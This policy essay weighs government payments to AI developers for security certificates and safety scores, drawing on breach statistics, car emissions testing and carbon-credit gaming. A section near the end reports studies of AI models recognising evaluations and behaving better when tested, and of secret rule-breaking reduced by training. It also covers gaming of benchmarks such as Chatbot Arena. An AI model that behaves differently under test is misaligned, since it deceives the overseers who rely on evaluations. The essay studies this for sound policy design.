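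These evaluations would be almost impossible to repeat for AI developers. Injuries are common, and McLeod's group could compare more than 25,000 firms in Alberta alone. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, a 14% difference can be distinguished from chance only after about 340 incidents in each. If ten developers each had a 3% chance of a theft every year, together they would suffer about one theft every three years, and it would take more than 2,000 years to observe enough. McLeod also learned which parts of the assessment predict injuries. A government would have no way to do this for theft, so it would have to use evidence from more frequent incidents, such as data breaches at ordinary companies with security certificates.

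## Do security certifications predict fewer breaches?

Breaches at ordinary companies are common enough to study. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), 82% of medium and large businesses reported some form of cyber incident. Tens of thousands of companies also hold security certificates, so it should be possible to find out whether the certificates help. To justify paying for an SL3 certificate on this evidence, a government would need to show three things:

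- Certified companies have fewer breaches than similar uncertified ones.
- Certification is the reason.
- The protection also works against the attackers most likely to steal model weights.

There is some evidence that certified organisations have fewer breaches, weaker evidence about the cause, and almost none about attackers backed by a state.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. The scheme requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers an online questionnaire, someone at board level signs it off, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

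The main reward is access to contracts. Some government contracts require the certificate. In the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) by DSIT, the British department for science and technology, 35% of the users surveyed gave this as their main reason for first getting one. Small firms also get free cyber insurance.

#### The 92% figure

In October 2024, the minister for cyber security said the government could now "prove" that the Cyber Essentials scheme works. According to Clark's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, certified organisations are 92% less likely than others to make a claim on their insurance. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the figure to the provider of the scheme's free insurance.

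Organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get the free policy if they certify the whole organisation and opt in, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance* from IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The policy pays at most £25,000, excludes the first £1,000 of a loss, and doesn't cover money stolen electronically. Organisations must renew their certificate to renew the policy.

This makes it hard to tell who the uncertified organisations in the comparison are. DSIT's evaluation quotes an earlier version of the figure, 80%, and describes the comparison group as organisations with "the same insurance policy" but no certificate. Since the free policy comes only with a certificate, these organisations presumably bought similar cover. Neither figure came with the number of claims or the size and industry of the organisations in each group.

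Organisations that buy insurance probably claim on it more readily than those that get it free. Suppose a group of 1,000 certified firms and a group of 1,000 uncertified firms each suffer 50 damaging attacks a year. The uncertified firms bought their insurance and claim for 40 of their attacks. The certified firms claim for only ten, because many of them have better cover elsewhere, have forgotten about the free policy, or lost less than £1,000. The certified firms then make 75% fewer claims despite suffering as many attacks.

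Different claiming habits might not explain all of the 92% gap, and the certificate probably does prevent some breaches, but we can't tell how many from this figure. The government could estimate this much better, because it knows which organisations hold certificates. There were 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, according to *Cybercrime*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). That is several times the number of certified firms in the Alberta injury study. But according to the same answer, the government holds no data on whether certified organisations reported an incident in the past year.

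#### The 2024 evaluation

DSIT's evaluation was not designed to fill this gap. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not count breaches, because a given organisation may rarely suffer one and may not admit it.

The survey answers are mostly opinions. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. But organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which the consultants attributed to overconfidence. The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to certification. The bodies that issue certificates emailed the survey to organisations they had assessed, and the consultants couldn't match these organisations with similar uncertified ones.

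The consultants asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each control without certification, on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 8.4 for secure settings, user accounts and updates to 9.2 for firewalls. Taken literally, these answers mean the scheme did little to increase adoption of the controls. The consultants suspect that organisations overestimate what they would have done unprompted, and some interviews support this. One large company said that nobody would have kept track of its 500 to 600 obsolete machines without the scheme.

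Certified organisations also report more attacks. DSIT cites an earlier survey in which 50% of certificate holders said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. The consultants think certified organisations are better at noticing attacks. Attacks may also lead organisations to get certified, since the 2026 survey found that organisations were more likely to improve their controls after an incident that did real damage. Either way, a payer that rewarded low numbers of reported attacks would favour organisations without the certificate.

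Selection is a particular concern because few organisations take part. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations were certified. According to DSIT, the share is 0.2% among businesses with fewer than ten staff and 31% among those with at least 250. As with safety certificates in Canada, the organisations that volunteer may be the ones that already take security seriously.

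#### Testing the controls on paper

Better evidence comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, in which Such, Ciholas and colleagues studied the controls themselves. They randomly chose 200 software vulnerabilities from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. After examining the equipment and practices of four small businesses, they found that 137 applied to at least one business. The five controls would fully block 95 of these (69%), partly block 40 (29%), and not block the other two.

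DSIT's evaluation, citing an earlier report on this research, says that the controls deal with 99% of vulnerabilities. That figure probably includes the partly blocked ones, since including them gives 135 out of 137, or 98.5%. But 38 of the 40 partly blocked ones stay open until a supplier releases a fix.

The study gives a plausible reason for the certificate to work, but it is not evidence that certified organisations have fewer breaches. Such and colleagues reviewed how the businesses' systems were set up, rather than attacking them, and assumed that staff followed the rules almost perfectly. They considered only remote attacks using widely available tools, and left out insiders, tricks such as phishing, and attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

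The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page claims protection against "almost all cyber threats", but DSIT's evaluation explains that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks. NCSC's promotional page, *Cyber Essentials*, describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and then saw security incidents fall by about 80%. This is encouraging because it measures incidents rather than insurance claims. But the page gives no figure for similar businesses over the same period, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

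### ISO 27001 and the payment-card standard

ISO 27001, the best-known international security standard, certifies how an organisation manages security. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, assesses the risks, and chooses controls to address them. An outside auditor checks that it does this properly. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have very different protections, and a certificate that covers a company's head office may not cover its data centres.

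Good studies of breach rates before and after ISO 27001 certification are hard to find. In DSIT's evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a company can pass a demanding audit of how it manages security without having all the basic controls in place. A government that paid for ISO 27001 certificates would have to specify which systems and controls each certificate must cover.

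PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, is more specific. It specifies the protections that companies handling card data must install, and large companies need an assessment every year. Yet some companies have lost large amounts of data soon after passing. The American retailer Target passed in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards. Heartland, a payment processor, passed in 2008, the same year hackers were collecting card data from its network.

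These cases show that a certificate doesn't guarantee security, but certificates may still help, since uncertified companies might have done even worse. Verizon, whose investigators examine breaches for the card industry, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had investigated over ten years fully met the standard when they were breached. This is weaker evidence that the standard works than it seems, because Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies still fully met it within a year of passing. If 70% of all companies fail the standard on a typical day, about 70% of breached companies would fail it even if it made no difference to security.

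Investigators also search a company much more thoroughly after a breach than an assessor does before one, so they are more likely to find a fault. If the industry treats every breached company as having broken the standard, no breach can ever be evidence against the standard. A government that pays for SL3 certificates should therefore record which certificates were valid on the day of a theft, whatever investigators find later.

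The rapid decline after an assessment is the more useful finding for AI. Unannounced checks during the year would make the certificate better evidence of how secure the developer usually is.

### When certificates attract the worst applicants

Some certificates are worse than no information. In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals that vouched for how they treated visitors' personal data. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked these sites against independent ratings of which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. He found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites with a rival seal that had somewhat stricter requirements were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

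The reason is that untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a seal. A site that visitors suspect of sending spam needs one more than a famous retailer does. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 sites are untrustworthy, and that 30% of these apply for a seal compared with 10% of the honest ones. If the issuer approves everyone, 106 sites get a seal and nine of them, or 8.5%, are untrustworthy, compared with 3% of all sites. The issuer has to reject six of the nine to bring the share back down to 3%, and more than six before a site with a seal is more likely to be trustworthy than the average site.

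Companies that apply for a demanding security certificate are likely to be more secure than average, because meeting the standard costs them less. An easy certificate attracts the companies that most need to look good. Paying companies to get an easy certificate makes this problem worse, since even those that don't care about their reputation will want the money. If a government paid AI developers to fill in a questionnaire about their own security, careless developers would have at least as much reason to apply as careful ones.

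### Paying hospitals for attested security

The closest case of public money for attested security is an American program that paid hospitals and doctors to use electronic health records. Congress created it in 2009 and provided up to $27 billion, according to *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014). To get the money, a hospital had to install certified software and put it to "meaningful use", for example by recording prescriptions in it. The hospital declared that it met these conditions, a step called attestation, and generally received the money without an inspection. The government audited some recipients.

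Security was a small part of this. Security Architecture (2010), a consultancy, noted that regulators proposed a single privacy and security measure of meaningful use in 2011, along with ten security requirements for the software. The measure asked each hospital to analyse the security risks to its records and correct the weaknesses it found. Federal privacy rules included a risk analysis, so in theory the government was paying for something the law already required, but many hospitals had neglected security. *Importance of security risk assessments rise with advent of electronic health records* (2011) cites a survey in which 70% of hospitals said that protecting patient data was not a top priority.

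#### More electronic records

The payments clearly increased the use of electronic records. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible, so other hospitals served as a comparison group. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs*, a report on a study of the program, the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore seem to have added about eight percentage points a year to the rise among eligible hospitals.

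More electronic records also meant more data for hackers to steal and staff to lose. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, found that introducing electronic records made a breach of patient data about three times as likely. A hospital could therefore meet the program's security condition and still be more exposed than when it kept paper records. A government that rewarded AI developers for better security with federal land or faster permits might similarly help them build more data centers that thieves could target.

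#### Breaches after attestation

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested whether hospitals had fewer breaches after attesting that they met the program's first set of standards. They used the same kind of matched comparison as McLeod's group did for injuries. The results depended on the type of breach:

| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
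| Attacks from outside | Fewer | No further improvement the next year |
| Accidents by staff | More | Fewer |
| Deliberate misuse by staff | No link | No link |

The fall in outside attacks is some of the best evidence that attaching a security condition to payments can reduce breaches. It also fits with hospitals fixing the obvious weaknesses to qualify and then stopping. The rise in accidents may have happened because staff were still learning the new systems, or because hospitals became better at noticing mistakes. A payer that judged the program on accidents in its first year would have concluded that the program had failed.

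But the study can't isolate the effect of the security condition. A hospital that attested had also installed certified software, changed how its staff worked, and received a payment it could spend on security. As in the Canadian studies, the hospitals may also have differed in ways that matching didn't account for. The study found no link between attestation and deliberate misuse, which is especially relevant to AI because an employee with access to model weights could steal them without breaking in.

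*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance made no difference to actual security in hospitals whose security operations were already mature. These hospitals may therefore have been free riders. The leading AI developers have large security teams, so a payment for basic controls would probably attract free riders too.

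#### Payments to doctors who didn't qualify

The program paid some doctors who hadn't met its conditions. In 2017, the inspector general of the health department examined a random sample of 100 doctors and other professionals who had received payments between 2011 and 2014. Fourteen had failed to meet the requirements or couldn't prove that they had met them. From this sample, the inspector general estimated that the government had wrongly paid $729 million out of $6.1 billion, or about 12%. The inspector general blamed the program's reliance on what doctors reported about themselves, with little review of their documents.

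Hospitals did better in a 2019 audit, which estimated incorrect payments of $93.6 million out of $10.8 billion, or less than 1%. But that audit mainly checked whether officials had calculated the amounts correctly, so the low figure is weak evidence of whether hospitals had analysed their security risks.

A document can prove that a hospital did a risk analysis without proving that the analysis was good. A hospital could also list its weaknesses, plan to fix them and then do nothing for a year. Shoja and Marakas call less committed adoption "symbolic" and expect hospitals that adopt this way to suffer more security failures. An AI developer could also document its risks without fixing them, which is a reason to pay for protections rather than paperwork.

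### RAND's security levels

Unlike Cyber Essentials, which describes controls, the five levels in RAND's 2024 report describe attackers and roughly what people, time and money they might use. The last column below is an inference from these descriptions, because RAND wrote the levels as guidance for developers, not as a certificate.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop | Rough size of the attack | What a certificate would have to establish |
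|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic controls are in place wherever the weights are |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The controls also hold up when professional testers attack them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | A long, targeted attack fails, and no ordinary employee can take the weights alone |
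| SL4 | State hackers on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million | Suppliers, buildings and staff can withstand spying as well as hacking |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | The weights stay safe even if the attacker has secret techniques and has compromised some of the equipment |

As of late 2026, nobody appears to certify any of these levels. The SL5 standard is still a first revision. Besides a list of requirements, a certification scheme needs assessors with the right skills, rules for when a developer fails, and a way to withdraw certificates. Ensuring that the assessors are independent is a separate problem. Until such a scheme exists, a developer that says it has reached SL3 is relying on its own assessment.

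SL1 and SL2 would be the easiest to certify, because existing schemes already check much of what they require. DSIT's evaluation put the average cost of getting Cyber Essentials at about £31,000 for a large organisation, including the cost of the controls. The $125 million assumed earlier for SL3 is vastly higher, which gives some idea of how far apart Cyber Essentials and SL3 are.

#### The cost of a realistic test

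Higher levels become too expensive to test by imitating the attacker. Suppose the government wants to be 95% confident that an attack of a given size would succeed less than 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, testers would have to try 59 times and fail every time, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At RAND's upper budgets, 59 attempts would cost about $590,000 for SL2, $59 million for SL3 and $590 million for SL4. The SL3 tests would cost more than the $50 million rebate.

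Assessors can reduce the cost by giving testers the plans of the system or letting them start with a stolen password or a cooperative employee. A single test of this kind can reveal more than several blind attempts. But it works only for attacks the testers know how to carry out. A private firm also can't legally blackmail a developer's staff or intercept its deliveries to tamper with its chips. To certify SL4 or SL5, assessors would therefore have to rely largely on reasoning about the design, such as whether the network holding the weights has any connection through which someone could copy them out. They would probably also need help from intelligence agencies, which know more about what other states can do.

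#### From common attacks to state attackers

Evidence from ordinary breaches supports paying for SL1 or SL2 but has little bearing on SL4 or SL5. An opportunistic hacker typically tries a few well-known methods and moves on if they fail, whereas a state that wants a particular developer's weights can keep looking for a weakness the developer missed.

If a developer blocks each of the 38 routes of attack in RAND's report 99% of the time, and failures are independent, a hacker who tries one route has a 1% chance of getting in, while an attacker who tries all 38 has a 32% chance. A developer can therefore stop almost all breaches by ordinary hackers and still face a large risk from a patient attacker. States may also know of software flaws that the supplier has not yet discovered, and prompt updates don't protect against those.

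A serious counterargument is that simple controls would protect against states too if states mostly use simple methods. According to Anne W, Cyber Essentials began with an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. British officials judged that capable attackers were behind all of them but had not used cutting-edge techniques, and that one or more of the five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

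Officials could see that basic controls would have blocked the attack, which is a good reason to require them at every level. But officials couldn't see what the attacker would have tried next. A capable attacker may use simple methods only because they work, and switch to better ones once they stop working.

The NCSC compares most cyber attacks to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. Fewer than 1% of British organisations are certified, so an ordinary hacker blocked by one organisation's firewall will soon find another target. Some of the breaches that certified organisations avoid may therefore happen to others instead, in which case certification prevents less harm overall than a comparison of certified and uncertified organisations suggests. A state that wants a frontier AI model has only about five developers to choose from, so it has much more reason to keep attacking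 the same one.

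## How are safety measures gamed once money depends on them?

A certificate that predicts fewer breaches today may stop doing so once a government pays $50 million for it. Most rewards for workplace safety and basic security certificates are small, and larger ones would give companies more reason to improve their scores without reducing harm. Companies can make improvements that last only for the test, choose what to submit, move harm to where nobody measures it, or create harm to be paid for removing it.

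### Improving only under test conditions

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) studies what happened when that changed. The EU announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and many countries began taxing cars by their official emissions, which are proportional to fuel consumption. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car.

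The official figure came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver followed a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill for cars. Reynaert and Sallee analysed 24 million visits to fuel stations by 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands to find out how much fuel the same cars used on the road. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for models released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. Consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. The gap grew from about 12% for the oldest models to almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the measured improvement since the policy began was false.

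Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which might make the gap larger in every year but doesn't explain why it grew. The growth remained when Reynaert and Sallee controlled for the model, the season and the distance driven, and it shrank only from about 41 to 34 percentage points when they allowed for the car's age. The gap grew for all the major carmakers. They all faced the new limits at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and the timing is the main evidence that the policy caused the growth.

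An AI developer could train a model on questions that resemble a published safety test. The model's score would then rise faster than its safety in ordinary use.

### Choosing what to submit

Carmakers also chose which car the laboratory tested. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified cars, so they removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. The official figure came from a car that nobody could buy. Reynaert and Sallee don't estimate how much of the gap came from these modifications.

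Rehse, Valet and Walter suggested measuring performance with Chatbot Arena, a public contest they expected to be difficult to game. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. TechCrunch reported that the version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before the release.

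A developer can get a higher score by testing many variants and reporting the best result, even if the variants are all equally good. If each score has a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 such variants will score about 20 points too high on average. A government that paid for high scores should therefore require developers to register every attempt, and it should have the assessor test the model that customers use.

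### Moving harm to where nobody measures it

A plug-in hybrid can run on petrol or on electricity from a charger. Its official emissions depend on an assumption about how much of the driving is electric. Suppose a car emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on petrol and none on electricity. If the rules assume that 80% of the driving is electric, its official figure is 30 grams. If drivers charge it so rarely that only 10% of the driving is electric, it actually emits 135 grams on average.

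*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used data from fuel meters inside about 8 million cars and found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official CO2 figure. The campaign group Transport & Environment made a similar comparison for 2024, which The Next Web reported in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

| New cars in the EU | Official emissions | Emissions on the road |
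|---|---|---|
| All cars, 2018 to 2023 | Fell 28% | Fell 15% |
| All except zero-emission cars, 2018 to 2023 | Fell 16% | Fell 1% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 to 2024 | Fell from 28 to 24 g/km | Rose from 138 to 145 g/km |

Carmakers don't decide how often drivers charge their cars, so this is less clearly deliberate than taping over seams. But the rules gave them credit for selling cars whose official figures left out most of their emissions. The Alberta employers that gave injured workers light duties instead of time off may have benefited in the same way, since the injuries moved into a category that received less attention.

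An AI developer could game a safety measure by securing the product that an assessor examines while offering the same capabilities through another product, or by using a riskier model only inside the company. A payment rule therefore has to cover every place where the developer runs its models.

### Creating harm in order to be paid for removing it

Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of CO2. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, plants could earn a credit for each tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. They could sell the credits to countries and companies that had to limit their emissions.

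Destroying one tonne of the waste gas HFC-23 earned 11,700 carbon credits. This cost less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. Even at €10 per credit, a plant could spend less than €11,700 to destroy a tonne and receive €117,000, so it was profitable to produce more of the gas.

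Two Russian projects at first calculated their credits using rules with safeguards against producing extra waste gas to earn more credits. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015) describes how they switched in June 2011 to a method without those safeguards. Their production of waste gas immediately jumped to unprecedented levels and stayed high, mostly because they produced more waste for each tonne of product. A third project never had safeguards. At one plant, waste of another potent gas, SF6, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

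Across the three projects, plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned without safeguards. The company that verified the reports from two of the projects raised no objection, even though those reports showed more gas burned than produced in some periods.

The plants destroyed the extra gas, so it did not warm the climate directly. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that the damage came from buyers who used the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. A government that paid AI developers for each serious vulnerability they fixed would give them a similar reason to write careless code. This could do more direct damage, because attackers might find the vulnerabilities first.

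#### When a strict baseline offsets gaming

The treaty's larger scheme for developing countries may have done better. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants there also responded to the money, producing significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for destroying it. But Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that the scheme also set strict baselines, so plants received nothing for some of the gas they destroyed.

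A study of 12 projects in China and Mexico found that, in its most likely scenario, the plants earned credits for 41,500 tonnes of HFC-23, including about 5,900 tonnes they would not have emitted without the scheme. They also destroyed about 5,900 tonnes without earning credits, so the two errors cancelled out. This result depends heavily on what the plants would have emitted without the scheme. Other scenarios range from 147 million tonnes of extra CO2-equivalent emissions to a reduction of more than 500 million tonnes.

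Strict baselines worked here because destroying the gas was so cheap that plants joined anyway. Reaching SL3 might cost a developer $125 million, so if a government paid for only part of the improvement, nobody might apply.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can also earn a safety payment without gaming the test, by building a more capable model. A model that knows more makes fewer factual errors, and one that understands instructions better is more likely to obey an instruction not to insult people. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. In April 2026, Arbel still listed this as an obstacle to writing clear safety standards.

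The two kinds of research also overlap. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give the example of training models on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they would rate highly. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more useful. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback, and none were about limiting the damage from a model that doesn't do what its developer intends. These figures are old and leave out unpublished work, but they suggest that a general reward for safety research would largely pay for work that developers already have commercial reasons to do.

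Suppose a government pays a developer $5 million for each point it adds to a model's safety score. Suppose also that in past models, each additional point of general capability usually raised the safety score by 0.8 points. If a new model gains 10 points on both, the developer earns $50 million, but eight of the ten safety points would be expected from the capability gain alone. Paying only for the other two would cost $10 million.

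This correction works like the weather adjustment in energy programs and has similar problems. The 0.8 is an estimate from past models and may not hold for the next one. A developer could also increase its payment by making the model look less capable on the general test. To prevent this, the government would have to take the capability score from a test on which the developer strongly wants to do well, such as one that customers use to choose a model.

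For some risks, safety scores tend to fall as models become more capable. A model that knows more biology will usually know more that could help someone make a weapon. Its developer may have to work hard just to keep the score from falling, and a payment for improvement would give the developer nothing for that work.

### Models that recognise tests

A car can detect a test only if an engineer programs it to, but AI models can sometimes recognise one without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real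 use.

Recognizing a test matters for payments only if it changes the model's behavior, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, found that the model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

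That same month, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules reduced such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to reason that it was in a test, and this reasoning made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

Suppose a government pays developers whose models misbehave in fewer than 2% of test runs. One model misbehaves 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 8% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in about 1.3% of test runs, so its developer is paid even though the rate in real use is 8%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 0.6%. The developer would appear to have halved the risk, but the rate in real use would still be 8%.

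Fines for fraud wouldn't solve this, because the developer may not know why its model did well. If the government refused to pay when a model often mentions that it suspects a test, developers would have a reason to train models not to mention it, and assessors would lose one of their best warning signs. It would be safer to require assessors to report how often a model seems to recognise the test, and to pay less for evidence from tests that it recognises easily.

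### Defences in test design

#### Secret and changing tests

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training its model on them. But running the test on the developer's own computers may reveal the questions, so the assessor needs either new questions each time or computers the developer can't monitor. The government also has to publish enough about the test for developers to know what they are working towards. And secrecy does little to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

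Europe's experience with car testing suggests that a better test can help for several years. In 2017, the EU began replacing its old laboratory test with one closer to ordinary driving. Based on drivers' fuel records, the gap between official and actual fuel use for petrol and diesel cars fell from about 37% in 2016 to 8% in 2018. It then grew to between 11% and 14% by 2022. The old test had been in use for about a decade before policy depended on it, whereas an AI safety test might need replacing every few months.

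Changing a test also makes it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, and companies that do well on the old test will oppose the change. The EU adjusted its assumption about plug-in hybrids in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. Carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled, and newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. A government that pays for AI safety should put the timetable for new tests in the original contract.

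#### Random spot checks

The EU now also checks cars outside the laboratory. According to the European Commission, every new car since 2021 has had a fuel meter inside it, and national authorities test cars already in use. An AI assessor could similarly use ordinary customer accounts to test a developer's model on random dates, or examine a sample of real conversations if privacy law allowed it.

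How well spot checks deter gaming depends on the penalty. Suppose a developer can game its way to a $50 million payment at almost no cost, and spot checks catch one gamer in five. If the only penalty is losing the payment, gaming is still profitable. To make it unprofitable, the government would have to add a fine of more than $200 million. If the checks caught half of all gamers, a fine of just over $50 million would be enough.

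#### Several measures at once

A developer that games one test may fail another. If it has an even chance of gaming each of five unrelated tests, its chance of gaming all five is about 3%. But tests often share a weakness. Europe, for example, used the same laboratory test for cars' CO2 limits, their limits on other pollutants and the labels that customers saw. If a model can detect all five safety tests, adding more tests of the same type won't help. Combining a laboratory test with an inspection of the developer's safeguards and evidence from real use would work better. Requiring a minimum result on each would stop a developer from offsetting a poor result on one with a good result on another.

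#### Payment in bands

The government could pay a fixed amount for any score within a band, such as 80 to 90, so that developers would gain nothing from small improvements within it, which may be noise or gaming. However, this gives a developer just below 90 a strong reason to gain the last few points. If its true score is 87 and the test has a typical random error of three points, it has a 16% chance of reaching 90 on any one attempt and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Bands therefore need a limit on retests and fairly small differences in payment between neighbouring bands.

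#### Weaker incentives

Smaller payments make gaming less profitable but also reduce the incentive for real improvements. The best payment size depends on how closely the measure tracks the harm. For HFC-23, Munnings and colleagues suggest paying plants directly for the equipment that destroys the gas. If the payment had covered only the cost, the Russian plants would have had no reason to produce more waste. An AI equivalent would be to reimburse the verified cost of a named safeguard, but this brings back the drawbacks of paying for inputs, including the incentive to inflate costs.

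### Would developers bother?

Arbel argues that modest subsidies don't justify elaborate schemes to divert research money, and that such schemes would put a developer's reputation at risk. That argument doesn't cover gaming tests, but Arbel also argues that prestige is hard to game, because a lab can't consistently fake the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard.

The evidence from cars counts against the first argument. A fine of €1,250 per car is modest compared with a car's price, yet the gap grew at every major carmaker. Much of the gaming was also simple, such as taping over seams, which costs almost nothing, and loose rules let companies do this without clearly cheating. The incentive to game a test depends on how the payment compares with the cost of gaming, not with the company's revenue. If a developer can raise its score enough to earn $50 million by having ten engineers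 prepare for the test for a month, it has a strong reason to do so even if it earns billions.

Reputation may also be a weak deterrent when every company games the measure. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the regulation roughly tripled the gain to a single carmaker from gaming while its competitors were honest. Buyers gained too, because gaming let carmakers comply more cheaply and pass on some of the savings. Customers who benefit from gaming are unlikely to punish it, and an AI developer's customers might similarly prefer a cheaper or less restricted model to one with an accurate safety score.

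But Arbel is right that the size of the reward matters. The insulation contractors in Illinois earned small bonuses under regular inspection, and the homes they insulated did use less gas. In the Llama 4 case, Meta entered a specially tuned model even though the Arena paid no prize, which suggests that prestige can also encourage gaming. Yet outsiders noticed within days because they could compare the entry with the model Meta had released. They couldn't check a developer's internal security this way, so reputation would be a much weaker safeguard for an SL3 certificate than for a public ranking.

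## Who can verify AI safeguards, and what keeps the verifier honest?

Secret tests and spot checks work only if the assessor wants to catch cheating. In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to rule out fees that depend on the findings. But they point out that an auditor may still expect to lose next year's work, or access to the developer's next model, if its report is harsh.

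Paying for safety would increase the pressure on auditors to be lenient. If a $50 million rebate depends on a $1 million audit, a developer can lose 50 times the audit fee over one bad report, so it has good reason to look for a more lenient auditor.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that an auditor's income can affect its judgment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

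### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep verifiers honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its high court has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The court anticipated conflicts of interest. An audit team can inspect at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm can't inspect the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can bar auditors who file inaccurate reports. These rules didn't work. Plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of the measurements alone, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

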